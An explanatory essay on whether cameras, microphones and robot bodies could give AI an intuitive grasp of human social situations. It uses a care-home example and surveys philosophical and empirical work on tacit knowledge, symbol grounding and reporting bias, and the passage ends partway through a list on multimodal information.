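# Can cameras, microphones and other sensors give AI an intuitive grasp of human social life?

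## What people grasp about a social situation without being told

People have an intuitive grasp of most social situations, meaning that they see at once what matters and what would be fitting to do, without being told. They notice that a conversation has turned sour, or that a guest wants to leave, usually before they could say how they know. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far computer systems can do the same. Many of the best-known systems learned mainly from written text, so one natural proposal is to add cameras, microphones, chemical sensors, devices worn on the body, and perhaps a robot body. The claim that AI systems lack this intuitive grasp is a hypothesis. They already match or beat people on some social tests and fall well short on others.

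### A care worker opens a door

An invented but ordinary example shows what this ability involves. At half past eight, a care worker in a residential home knocks and carries breakfast into a resident's room. The resident, who is eighty-four, is sitting on the edge of the bed, facing the window. She says "Good morning" and then says she is fine. Within seconds the care worker knows that something is wrong and that this is not the time to talk about it. She puts the tray down quietly, rests a hand on the woman's shoulder, promises to come back in ten minutes and leaves the door ajar.

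A transcript of the visit would contain almost nothing of this. The care worker drew on several sources at once:

- The written file lists the resident's medicines, a fall in March, and the date on which her husband died, which happens to be this week.
- Sight gives her the stooped back, the gaze that stays on the window, and a photograph that has moved from the shelf to the blanket.
- The tone of voice undercuts the words. "I'm fine" came late and flat.
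- A faint smell of urine suggests a bad night, or possibly an infection, which in old people can itself cause low mood and confusion.
- Through her hand she feels a shoulder that is tense but does not pull away.
- Eight months of acquaintance have taught her that this woman likes to be alone when she is sad, and then likes tea. The man across the corridor would want company.
- She is responsible for the resident. That adds no fact about her, but it is why the care worker looks closely in the first place, and why she will be back in ten minutes to rule out illness.

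No single item is conclusive. A flat voice might mean a cold, and the smell and the photograph suggest quite different explanations. Devices could record much of the list. A camera could record the posture, a microphone the voice, pressure and temperature sensors the shoulder, and an electronic nose (an array of chemical sensors whose combined response characterises an odour) the smell. Acquaintance is harder to record, because a device would have to have been present for those eight months, and no instrument records responsibility.

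### The world that people take for granted

The care worker also relied on things that aren't on the list because everyone in the building takes them for granted. People knock on a closed door, and "I'm fine" is often a request to drop the subject. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) called this background the life-world, meaning the everyday world that people share and take for granted before they have any theory about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Edmund Husserl* describes him as the founding father of phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. In the passages that New Learning Online's *Edmund Husserl on the Lifeworld* reproduces, he argues that scientific truths rest on "everyday practical situational truths". A doctor who measures the resident's blood pressure still has to recognise the patient, read the dial and trust a colleague's note, and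 no theory of blood pressure establishes any of that.

Husserl cared most about structures that all experience shares. The philosopher Christoph Durt argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld* (2022) that AI requires a broader concept of the lifeworld, one that includes common sense, language, culture and the rules that order ordinary activities. The care home example requires this broader sense too.

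Alfred Schutz (1899–1959), a Viennese banker and philosopher who later taught in New York, sorted other people by the kind of access one has to them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alfred Schutz* explains. Consociates share a time and a place and can see each other's bodies, so each can correct a wrong impression of the other on the spot. Contemporaries share only the time, so one has to infer what they are like from letters or reports. The result is a type, such as the grieving widow or the difficult patient, which may not fit the person. The resident is the care worker's contemporary while she reads the file at the desk, and they become consociates when she opens the resident's door.

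Software that receives only text is not present with the people it reads about. A camera brings it closer to being present, but it is unclear how much closer, because the relation Schutz describes between consociates, people who share a time and place, is mutual. They follow each other's experience as it unfolds and are, in his phrase, "growing older together". He also thought that one person's stream of experience never fully coincides with another's. Even a care worker who is with a resident may be wrong about them, and any fair comparison with a machine has to allow for that.

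Schutz distinguishes two kinds of motive. An "in-order-to" motive is the aim of an act. In this case, the resident faces the window to avoid talking. A "because" motive is the past that led to the act, here a death two years ago. A person in the room may pick up the resident's aim from her posture, but must already know about the death, from the file or from acquaintance with her. A sensor installed that morning would have no record of it.

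### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

If asked how she knew, the care worker will mention the voice or the photograph and then run out of words. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know and use but cannot fully put into words. He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a familiar face, which one can pick out among a million without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an article on later work in this tradition, points out that Polanyi's statement is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can tell everything they know at one time, or that nobody could ever tell some of it. The difference matters for AI because, if the care worker could in principle write everything down bit by bit, more and better text might be enough.

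The sociologist Harry Collins answers that the term covers three different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, names them relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but happens to be unsaid. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. The night staff may all know that the resident sleeps badly after her son telephones, but none of them has written it down because nobody asked. Collins came to the subject in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that no scientist had managed it from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. He later judged that much of what they learned from each other was relational, so someone could in principle have written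 it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Polanyi supplied the physics. A rider who tilts by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, so the curve must be wider at higher speeds and tighter at greater tilts. No human rides by this formula, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might. In the care home, knowing how much of a frail person's weight to take as she stands up is somatic tacit knowledge.

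Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by living among its members. Collins discusses a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still pass, because that standard is one that people share. Similar shared standards determine how long a silence may last before it becomes neglect, and whether a hand on the shoulder comforts or patronises. These standards vary between countries and generations, and probably between care homes. Collins holds that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that this is not a prophecy.

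The three kinds of knowledge mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, so people seldom notice the differences. But the differences matter a lot to someone deciding whether to buy a sensor. Asking a better question or keeping a fuller file can fill a gap in relational knowledge. A microphone in the staff room would also help, but only because staff say things there that they never type. Somatic knowledge concerns forces, movements and temperatures, which instruments measure well.

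Even a perfect recording may not settle a question that depends on collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute with a greeting. Anyone can salute again by repeating the movement, but a greeting has to change with the company, and the same gesture in the wrong setting may come across as a joke or an insult. A camera captures the gesture in either case, but whether it is friendly or rude depends on the practice around it.

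Sensors might still matter because they could let a machine spend time with people who already know the social practices. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) suggests that a machine would need something like a family upbringing to have humanlike moral judgement. It would have to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child does. He no longer thinks this is beyond future technology, but he does not promise that it would work.

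One reason for caution about the scheme is that Collins has drawn the line in the wrong place before. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins once argued computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because doing so takes irreducibly social knowledge. Driverless taxis now do it in several cities. Either driving needs less collective knowledge than he thought or machines can pick up more of it, and the taxis alone do not show which.

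*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises the other objection, that Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of it. If a robot could ride by the formula, we would learn something about riding, but the human cyclist's knowledge would be as tacit as before. This seems right, and likewise a machine that did the proper thing at the resident's door in the care home would not have shown how the care worker does it.

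### How words get their meaning

A related problem is how words get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one meaningless sign with others, so the learner never reaches the things the signs are about. Harnad asked how the meanings of symbols could be intrinsic to the system that manipulates them, instead of depending on the people who read its output. Grounding is the missing connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the point to text in general, since written words are also symbols and are ungrounded in the same way. A dictionary may define "sulky" as "resentful" and "resentful" as "bitter",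 but no entry connects these words to an actual sulky person, such as a woman facing a window.

Harnad thought that connecting a finished symbol system to peripheral devices, such as cameras, "trivializes" the problem, because the hard part is picking out which things in the world a symbol refers to. He proposed building from the senses upwards. A system would first form iconic representations, which are internal analogues of what reaches the sensory surface, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. These are enough to tell two inputs apart. To recognise something as a horse, the system also needs categorical representations, which are detectors that keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else. Names attach to those categories, and strings of names inherit their grounding, so a child who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence.

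The philosopher John Searle was less hopeful. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, he imagined himself in a room, following rules that let him return perfect Chinese answers without understanding a word. He replied that adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", as quoted in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle also aimed his objection at neural networks, whereas Harnad had in mind only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules and expected neural networks to be part of the solution. Today's language models are neural networks, so Harnad's dictionary argument does not automatically apply to them.

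### Models, sensors and robots

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Collins compares it to the predictive text on a phone, carried on for whole paragraphs. It contains a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that are adjusted during training to improve the predictions. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance on people's rankings of its answers. A text-only model has been given only written text. A multimodal model also takes in at least one other kind of data, such as images, video or sound, which the system converts into numbers the network can process along with the words. In the care home, a text-only model could work with the file and whatever the staff typed, while a multimodal one could also take in the stooped back and the flat voice.

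Neither model needs a body. Non-robotic software, such as the software in a speaker with a camera on the resident's shelf, may receive sensor data, and may talk or use digital tools, but it has no body to move. A robot perceives and acts in the physical world, which researchers call embodiment. It can go round the bed to see her face, put the tray down in the wrong place, or be pushed away. If the shelf device and the robot ran the same model on identical sensors and the robot did better, its advantage would come from moving and from what followed from its movements.

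### Three views, and three things "understanding" can mean

One view is that text already contains intuitive social understanding, because people have put so much of their social life into writing. Another is that software needs more senses but no body, since writing only partly captures gaze, posture and tone. The third is that recordings will never be enough without a body, something at stake, or an upbringing among people.

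People with these views can talk past one another because "understanding" can mean three different things. A system might behave appropriately, saying little and coming back in ten minutes. It might represent the situation as people do, with internal states that track grief, privacy and possible illness, and that would guide it in a case unlike any it had encountered. Or it might experience the situation, so that the silence in the room feels heavy to it.

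Durt distinguishes behaviour from how it is produced, using the example of someone who looks up the solutions in the teacher's manual. The answers are intelligent, but the way of getting them is not. He argues that AI can navigate the life-world in ways that make sense to people without consciously experiencing it. A self-driving car, for example, must respond to a stop sign or to a pedestrian who is about to cross. Some of his remarks on what AI systems could do in 2022 are out of date, but the distinction does not depend on them.

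Each achievement requires different evidence. Researchers can test for fitting behaviour by observing what a system does. To test for humanlike representation, they have to vary the situation, remove one kind of input, or compare the system's errors and internal states with people's. There is no agreed test for experience.

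## The view that text already carries this understanding

People who think that text is enough argue that writers draw on their experience of social situations. A care worker who notes "said she was fine, left the tray, went back after ten minutes" was in the room, and her words depend on what she noticed there and what she expects her colleagues to know already. The training text of a large language model includes millions of web pages and hundreds of thousands of books, which describe a great many bereavements, awkward breakfasts and guests who stayed too long. On this view, a program that learns to continue such writing would pick up a good deal about the situations behind it.

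### From the next word to the situation behind it

The argument from prediction has four steps:

1. What people write depends on the situations they have lived through, including things they perceived or took for granted and never mention.
2. Text therefore carries information about those situations.
3. Training pushes a language model to predict the next word as well as it can.
4. For some passages, the predictions can be reliably good only if something inside the model keeps track of the situation. Enough training on varied enough text will therefore tend to produce internal states that do so.

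The first two steps are hard to deny. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this information the "imprint" that the world has left on language. Some of it is in word order. Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and people say "here and there", naming the nearer place first.

Text can convey some of the life-world even though people rarely write it down, because their omissions form a pattern. Few care reports mention that the worker knocked, but writers do remark on someone who barged in. To predict well both the passages that mention barging in and those that leave out knocking, a model has in effect to treat knocking as normal. A model can learn assumptions that millions of writers share this way, but not what only the night staff know about one resident.

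The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and some of the clearest evidence for that step comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, with no built-in knowledge of the board or the rules, yet it developed internal states that encode the position on the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* that interpretability research on networks of this kind indicates that such states causally affect the moves the networks predict.

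Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a page about a woman at a window doesn't determine what she feels. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the statistical structure of language, plus an enormous amount of text, is enough to predict language without any grounding. It offers as proof that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. But passing shows how good the predictions are, and the dispute is about what produces them. The Othello researchers had to look inside the network to find out. Language models also predict well which everyday acts people will call appropriate, but that alone doesn't reveal how they do it.

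### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never seen provide a test of how much language can teach, because colour can't be touched or heard and they must learn about it largely from what others say. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted in the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), describes an intuition, dating back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

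People can learn a good deal about colour without seeing it. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Bedny's team found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early blind people even judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

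Animals are a harder case. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. A later study, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, describes the blind and sighted groups' results as broadly similar, with notable differences in how they sorted animals by colour, size, height, shape and texture. Blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

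In an earlier experiment that *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* also recounts, most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. When asked to sort the same items into groups, however, they did not use colour. So blind people share with the sighted how colours relate to one another, and the colours of many things that people often talk about. They are less sure of particular animals, and colour doesn't seem to come to mind when nobody has asked about it. The sorting result matters most here, since an intuitive grasp consists largely in what comes to mind unasked. (It may also just be sensible. Someone who can't see colours has little reason to sort by them.)

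One account of how blind people learn what things look like is that they track which words occur together, such as "yellow", "ripe" and "banana". Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, proposed that blind people also reason from what an object is for. The researchers asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours man-made objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, where having many colours helps only one of the two do its job. The researchers also put the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI.

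All three gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Agreement was nevertheless uneven, as these rank correlations show (1 would mean an identical ordering):

| Who is compared | All objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
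| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The first column averages individual participants' correlations and the second compares group averages, so figures can be compared only within a column. On the finer measure, GPT-4 resembled the blind participants more than the sighted ones, as one would expect if both had learned about colour from language. Hauptman and colleagues think GPT-4 and the blind participants learned it in partly different ways. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase that makes sense only coming from the sighted writers whose text it learned from.

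These results partly support the view that text is enough. The blind participants could touch, hear and smell, and had lived among other people for decades. Their results show that language can stand in for one missing sense in someone who has the others. Only the GPT-4 rows concern a system with no senses, and a newer model might well do better. Access to images does not guarantee humanlike knowledge of colour either. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, report that even when vision models retain colour information, their judgements of similarity differ systematically from human perception.

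### Chalmers on thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether a being without senses could think. He challenges the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses, disputing its premise that genuine thought requires senses.

Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. An earlier version of the idea is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who is created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers starts with arithmetic, where a pure thinker might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless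 something defeats the inference.

Chalmers then considers what might rule out a pure thinker. Perhaps every concept consists partly of sensory experience, or all thinking involves the body, or every thought depends on links to the environment. In each case he finds it plausible that some thinking is like this, but much less plausible that all of it is. He admits that these quick arguments are "far from conclusive". Someone could reply that we find the pure thinker easy to imagine only because we don't know what thinking requires, and Chalmers allows that research might uncover a hidden essence of thought that ties it to sensing, at least in humans.

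A pure thinker, one without senses, could not fully possess the concepts of red, painful, loud, walking or dancing, and perhaps not the ordinary concept of space. It also could not think "that one" about something in view. Language would fill some of these gaps. A thinker that also receives and produces words could come to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, as most people did. It could use "red" knowledgeably while relying on other people for part of the meaning. Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses does not rule out thought, but he does not claim that they actually think.

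These gaps matter for the care home because pain, loudness, bodily movement and "that one" are much of what the care worker relied on. Chalmers replies that incomplete concepts need not mean worse performance. If someone spelled out all the information in an image as text, a powerful enough text-only model should do about as well with it as a multimodal one. He notes that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 scored much the same on standardised tests such as law school exams. He also suggests that extensive training on text may supply much of the practical background that critics in the tradition of the philosopher Martin Heidegger thought disembodied machines must lack.

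Law exams consist of words, so passing them is little evidence that a model can read posture. A larger difficulty is that the comparison assumes both models receive the same information, when nobody has typed out a description of the room at half past eight in the morning. Even if Chalmers is right about what a text-only model could do with a full description, somebody or something has to notice what belongs in it.

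### Which kind of grounding a language model needs

Chalmers's argument concerns thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask something narrower, whether a model's internal states can be about anything in the world. They call this the vector grounding problem, because a neural network computes with vectors (lists of numbers) where Harnad's systems used symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* separates five things that people mean by grounding:

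- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the name "Paris" is connected to the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to representations of perception and movement. For "football", these might include the sound and feel of kicking a ball.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other, for instance by asking someone to rephrase.
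- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to stored information, such as a medical database.

They argue that language models need referential grounding, since the other kinds of grounding, including Harnad's own sensorimotor solution, only tie one representation to another. To illustrate this, they imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements, and it would have far more information about the world than any text-only model, but it would still be learning from other people's interactions with the world.

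Internal states with the right structure are not enough for grounding either. When researchers showed the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes for a few colours, it produced good codes for others. Text-only and image-only models also develop more similar internal structures as they grow, and some researchers have based a "Platonic representation hypothesis" on this trend. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't count such matches as grounding by themselves, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of objects.

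On this view, a state represents something in the world only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and training or evolution must have selected it because it carries that information. Text can satisfy the first condition through testimony, which is how most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. The second condition is needed because a representation must be capable of being wrong, whereas smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

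A model trained to predict the next word is judged only on its words. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a further standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers usually add. People rank a model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. Developers adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Where the rankings reward truth, internal states survive this training partly because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction alone may be enough to set a standard beyond words in closed domains such as board games.

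On this account, referential grounding doesn't require extra senses or a body, and neither guarantees it. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, used a language model to break requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Whether the robot delivered the apple never affected the model's weights, so on this account the robot body added nothing to what the model's words were about. According to the 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics link perception, action and success in training.

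*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is no evidence of understanding. The question is fair, since Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that grounded states need not bring understanding. A model could have a state that is about grief in their sense and still be poor at noticing grief. Referential grounding answers the objection that text-only models have no connection to the world, but their social ability has to be tested by experiment.

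### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of that charge in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the undersea cable and detects the statistical patterns in the signals. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both islanders itself, though it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller write, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that a system trained only on form "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

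The octopus could learn quite a lot, including which signals open and close a conversation, what usually follows news of a storm, and that one islander goes quiet after certain messages while the other wants a joke. That may be all it needs to pass the time by telegraph. It could not learn anything that leaves no trace in the messages, such as the shape of a coconut if neither islander ever describes one. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult.

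Language models now answer that sort of question plausibly, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* already observed in 2023. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model has learned from text about coconuts, levers and shipwrecks by people who had seen them. The octopus's failure is therefore due at least as much to having so few messages as to missing senses. It does have eyes and arms, and might have handled a sunken coconut, but nothing connects the object with the signal for it. A camera would not help a language model either unless something connected its images with the words.

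The remaining objection is about meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they think that recovering intentions "from the forms alone is hopeless". *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* likewise holds that a speaker's intentions determine which of several interpretations is right, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. Whether a model has intentions of its own matters for whether it means what it writes, but to understand the resident's "I'm fine", it would need to work out her intention. Researchers can measure how well it does that.

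Suppose the islanders discover the octopus but keep consulting it, marking each reply as good or bad. If they build the catapult before marking the instructions for it, they will give good marks to instructions that work with real coconuts and rope. The octopus's replies will then reflect how coconuts behave, even though it has never seen one. If the islanders mark each reply as soon as it arrives, the octopus learns only what sounds convincing. Training on approval therefore connects a model to the facts only as far as the people who approve have checked them.

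Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model trained on human ratings still borrows its connection to the world from the raters. Theories that explain meaning by selection became credible by explaining animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and he thinks they are less convincing when the selection is for adequate language. Ma and Narayanan, who deny that prediction needs grounding, view human feedback more favorably, as a grounded source of value from which a model can learn which outcomes are better.

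Cojocariu's objection has some force for coconuts, because facts about them don't depend on what the islanders think. But whether a condolence message is kind depends partly on how people take it, so their approval is part of what the model has to learn. Training on approval therefore teaches shared social standards more directly than it teaches physical facts. However, the people who approve are usually not the people concerned. A rater who prefers one written condolence to another is judging it as a stranger, from the text alone, and the resident might have wanted no message at all.

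## The view that software needs more senses but no body

People who take the middle position agree that a language model can learn a great deal about social life from writing, but think it misses what people in the same room can see, hear or smell. They think cameras and microphones could supply much of that. They don't think the model also needs a body, so a speaker with a camera on the resident's shelf might be enough.

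### What people don't bother to write down

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), the computer scientists Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrase counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". They used the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

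Part of their explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which is why nobody mentions "the man with two legs". Writers also leave out what seems trivial, even when it is unusual. Someone writing the resident's file could easily consider it trivial that a photograph has moved from a shelf to a blanket, and leave it out.

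*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) calls perception "the foremost source of reporting bias", because people don't write down what they assume others also see and hear. For example, two care workers who were both in the room have no reason to tell each other that the resident was facing the window. So text tends to have the least detail about situations where people rely most on what everyone present can perceive.

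Writing often implies some of the obvious facts that people leave unstated. A complaint that a colleague barged in, for example, implies that people shouldn't enter that way. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that the speaker expected it to break. Large models seem able to use such hints. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded from tests on colour that reporting bias inherently limits text-only models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models for the typical colours of objects and found that the models could overcome some of this bias.

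Reporting bias affects a language model in two ways, though. It distorts the training text, which a larger model can partly make up for. It also leads the staff to leave details out of what they type today, and a larger model helps little with that.

### Captions leave out the obvious too

Adding pictures to the training data does not automatically solve the problem, because models often learn what pictures show from captions, which are also written by people. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone who posts a photo of 37 people at a game is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, actually describe where one thing is in relation to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

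Models trained on such data did badly on what the captions omit. In one test, a model saw a picture and had to pick the one true statement out of four, each saying what an object is *not*. People got every question right. OpenAI's o1 scored 65%, the best of any model tested, and GPT-4o scored 22%, slightly below chance. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. In one family of models with public training data, more data and larger networks helped noticeably with counting but hardly at all with negation, position or time.

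Asking people for the missing details helped more. When Kamath and colleagues gave people 100 photos and a standard captioning instruction, 2 captions contained a relevant negation and 2 a relation in time. Asking for both raised these counts to 52 and 44. In Collins's terms, much of what captions omit is relational tacit knowledge, which people can put into words but don't. However, people told to mention numbers and positions did not start mentioning time as well, so whoever writes the instructions has to know what is missing. That is much harder for a social scene, such as an awkward breakfast, than for counting, where it is easy.

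A camera records all 37 people, whether or not anyone counts them. The middle position is therefore stronger if software also learns from the recordings themselves, for instance by predicting what happens next, and not only from what people chose to write in the captions. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that, in an earlier generation of models, multimodal ones had learned more than text-only ones about how things look, but reporting bias still affected their answers.

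### Five world scopes

Bisk and colleagues sort learners into five "world scopes" by how much of the world they can access. They give a condition that a learner must meet to belong to each of the upper three.

| World scope | What the learner has | It does not count unless |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A curated collection of text | |
| Internet | Text on the scale of the web | |
| Perception | Sights, sounds and touch | it would fail without perception |
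| Embodiment | Actions in a physical or virtual world | nobody could list all its actions and their consequences |
| Social | Dealings with people | its goals require cooperation with a person |

On the obvious reading, non-robotic software stops at perception. Bisk and colleagues expected a system at that level, with endless video of daily life, to suffer less from reporting bias than any text-only system. They also expected it to fail on the question whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, since it has never thrown anything. (As a test this has aged badly. People have written enough about plates and frisbees for a model to answer from text.)

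The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. Bisk and colleagues count an agent in a simulated house as embodied, so some software can move beyond perception without a physical body. The scopes are also nested, so a social learner should have gone through embodiment first. Yet the device on the shelf might need a resident's cooperation to achieve anything, and nobody could list every effect a badly chosen sentence might have on her. The device could therefore meet a literal reading of the last two conditions without moving.

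Bisk and colleagues would probably not accept this, because they ask for more than conversation at the social level. They say a chatbot can be used to study social principles and still lack social standing. They want an agent that persists through time and has its own history with particular people, so it could learn, for example, that "Don't be a fool!" hurts someone who once struggled at school. The care worker's eight months with the resident are a history of this kind, but it isn't obvious that such a history depends on having a body.

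### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan go further than Bisk and colleagues and argue that intelligence requires no embodiment at all, even a virtual one. A good deal depends on their definitions:

- An **agent** senses and acts in an environment continuously, and its outputs affect its later inputs. The environment may be entirely digital.
- **Grounding** gives symbols consistent, causal values that depend on things outside the symbols.
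- **Embodiment** is spatial presence in the physical world.
- **Intelligence** is the possession of four properties, which they extract from five published definitions.

They then take the four properties in turn, starting with motivation. An agent with a goal must rank some states above others. Symbols have no built-in ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside them. They think the second property, prediction, is the only one that doesn't need grounding. The third, understanding causality, requires an agent to act and observe what changes, which it can do in any environment with consistent rules. The fourth, learning from experience, requires a grounded standard of better and worse and a way to improve. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both. They conclude that three of the four properties need grounding and that none needs a body.

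Their example is a language model that runs on a server, writes its own tools and has to earn money online. It might sell code fixes, compare the income from each line of work, and expand the best one. A cooperative person transfers money for it and gets it past checks that keep out bots.

Ma and Narayanan say it "may be true" that physical intuition, the feel for how objects fall, slip and collide, requires a body, but they argue that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without this intuition. They add that AI could in theory learn it from recordings, since AI systems have picked up concepts such as gravity from images alone. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire it.

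They make no corresponding claim about social intuition. They list socialising, recognising emotions and grasping objects among the things that people find easy and computers find hard, but their reply covers only the physical case. They also treat affect and consciousness as human properties that intelligence doesn't require.

Their first reply does not apply to social life. An agent can avoid gravity by staying online, but it still has to deal with people if it works for them, and even the money-making agent has customers. The second reply applies better. Grief affects posture and voice, and a system could learn from recordings what usually follows those changes. But a video of a dropped glass also shows whether it broke, while a video of a silence may never show what the silence meant. The proper length of a silence also varies between care homes, unlike gravity. However, people write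 far more about feelings and manners than about how a cup feels just before it slips, so software starts with more social knowledge than physical knowledge.

On balance, the argument makes it plausible that social intuition needs no body, but does not prove it. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that recognising a feeling depends on having feelings. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) starts from the opposite premise, that people have access to the world only through their bodies and make sense of it in an environment they share with others.

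### What a sensor adds, in bits

Ma and Narayanan suggest that combining several channels can make up for what text alone fails to convey. Information theory offers a way to measure by how much. Let Y be the fitting response, T the available text and X the signal from a sensor. The sensor adds the conditional mutual information

I(Y; X | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, X)

Here H(Y | T) is the average uncertainty about the fitting response that remains after reading the text, and H(Y | T, X) is what remains after also using the sensor. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

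Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, divide the information that two channels provide into parts:

- **Redundant** information (R) is available from either channel. The resident says she is sad, in a sad voice.
- **Unique** information (U) is available from one channel only. The smell that suggests an infection has no counterpart in what she says.
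- **Synergistic** information (S) appears only when someone combines the two, as with many sarcastic remarks.

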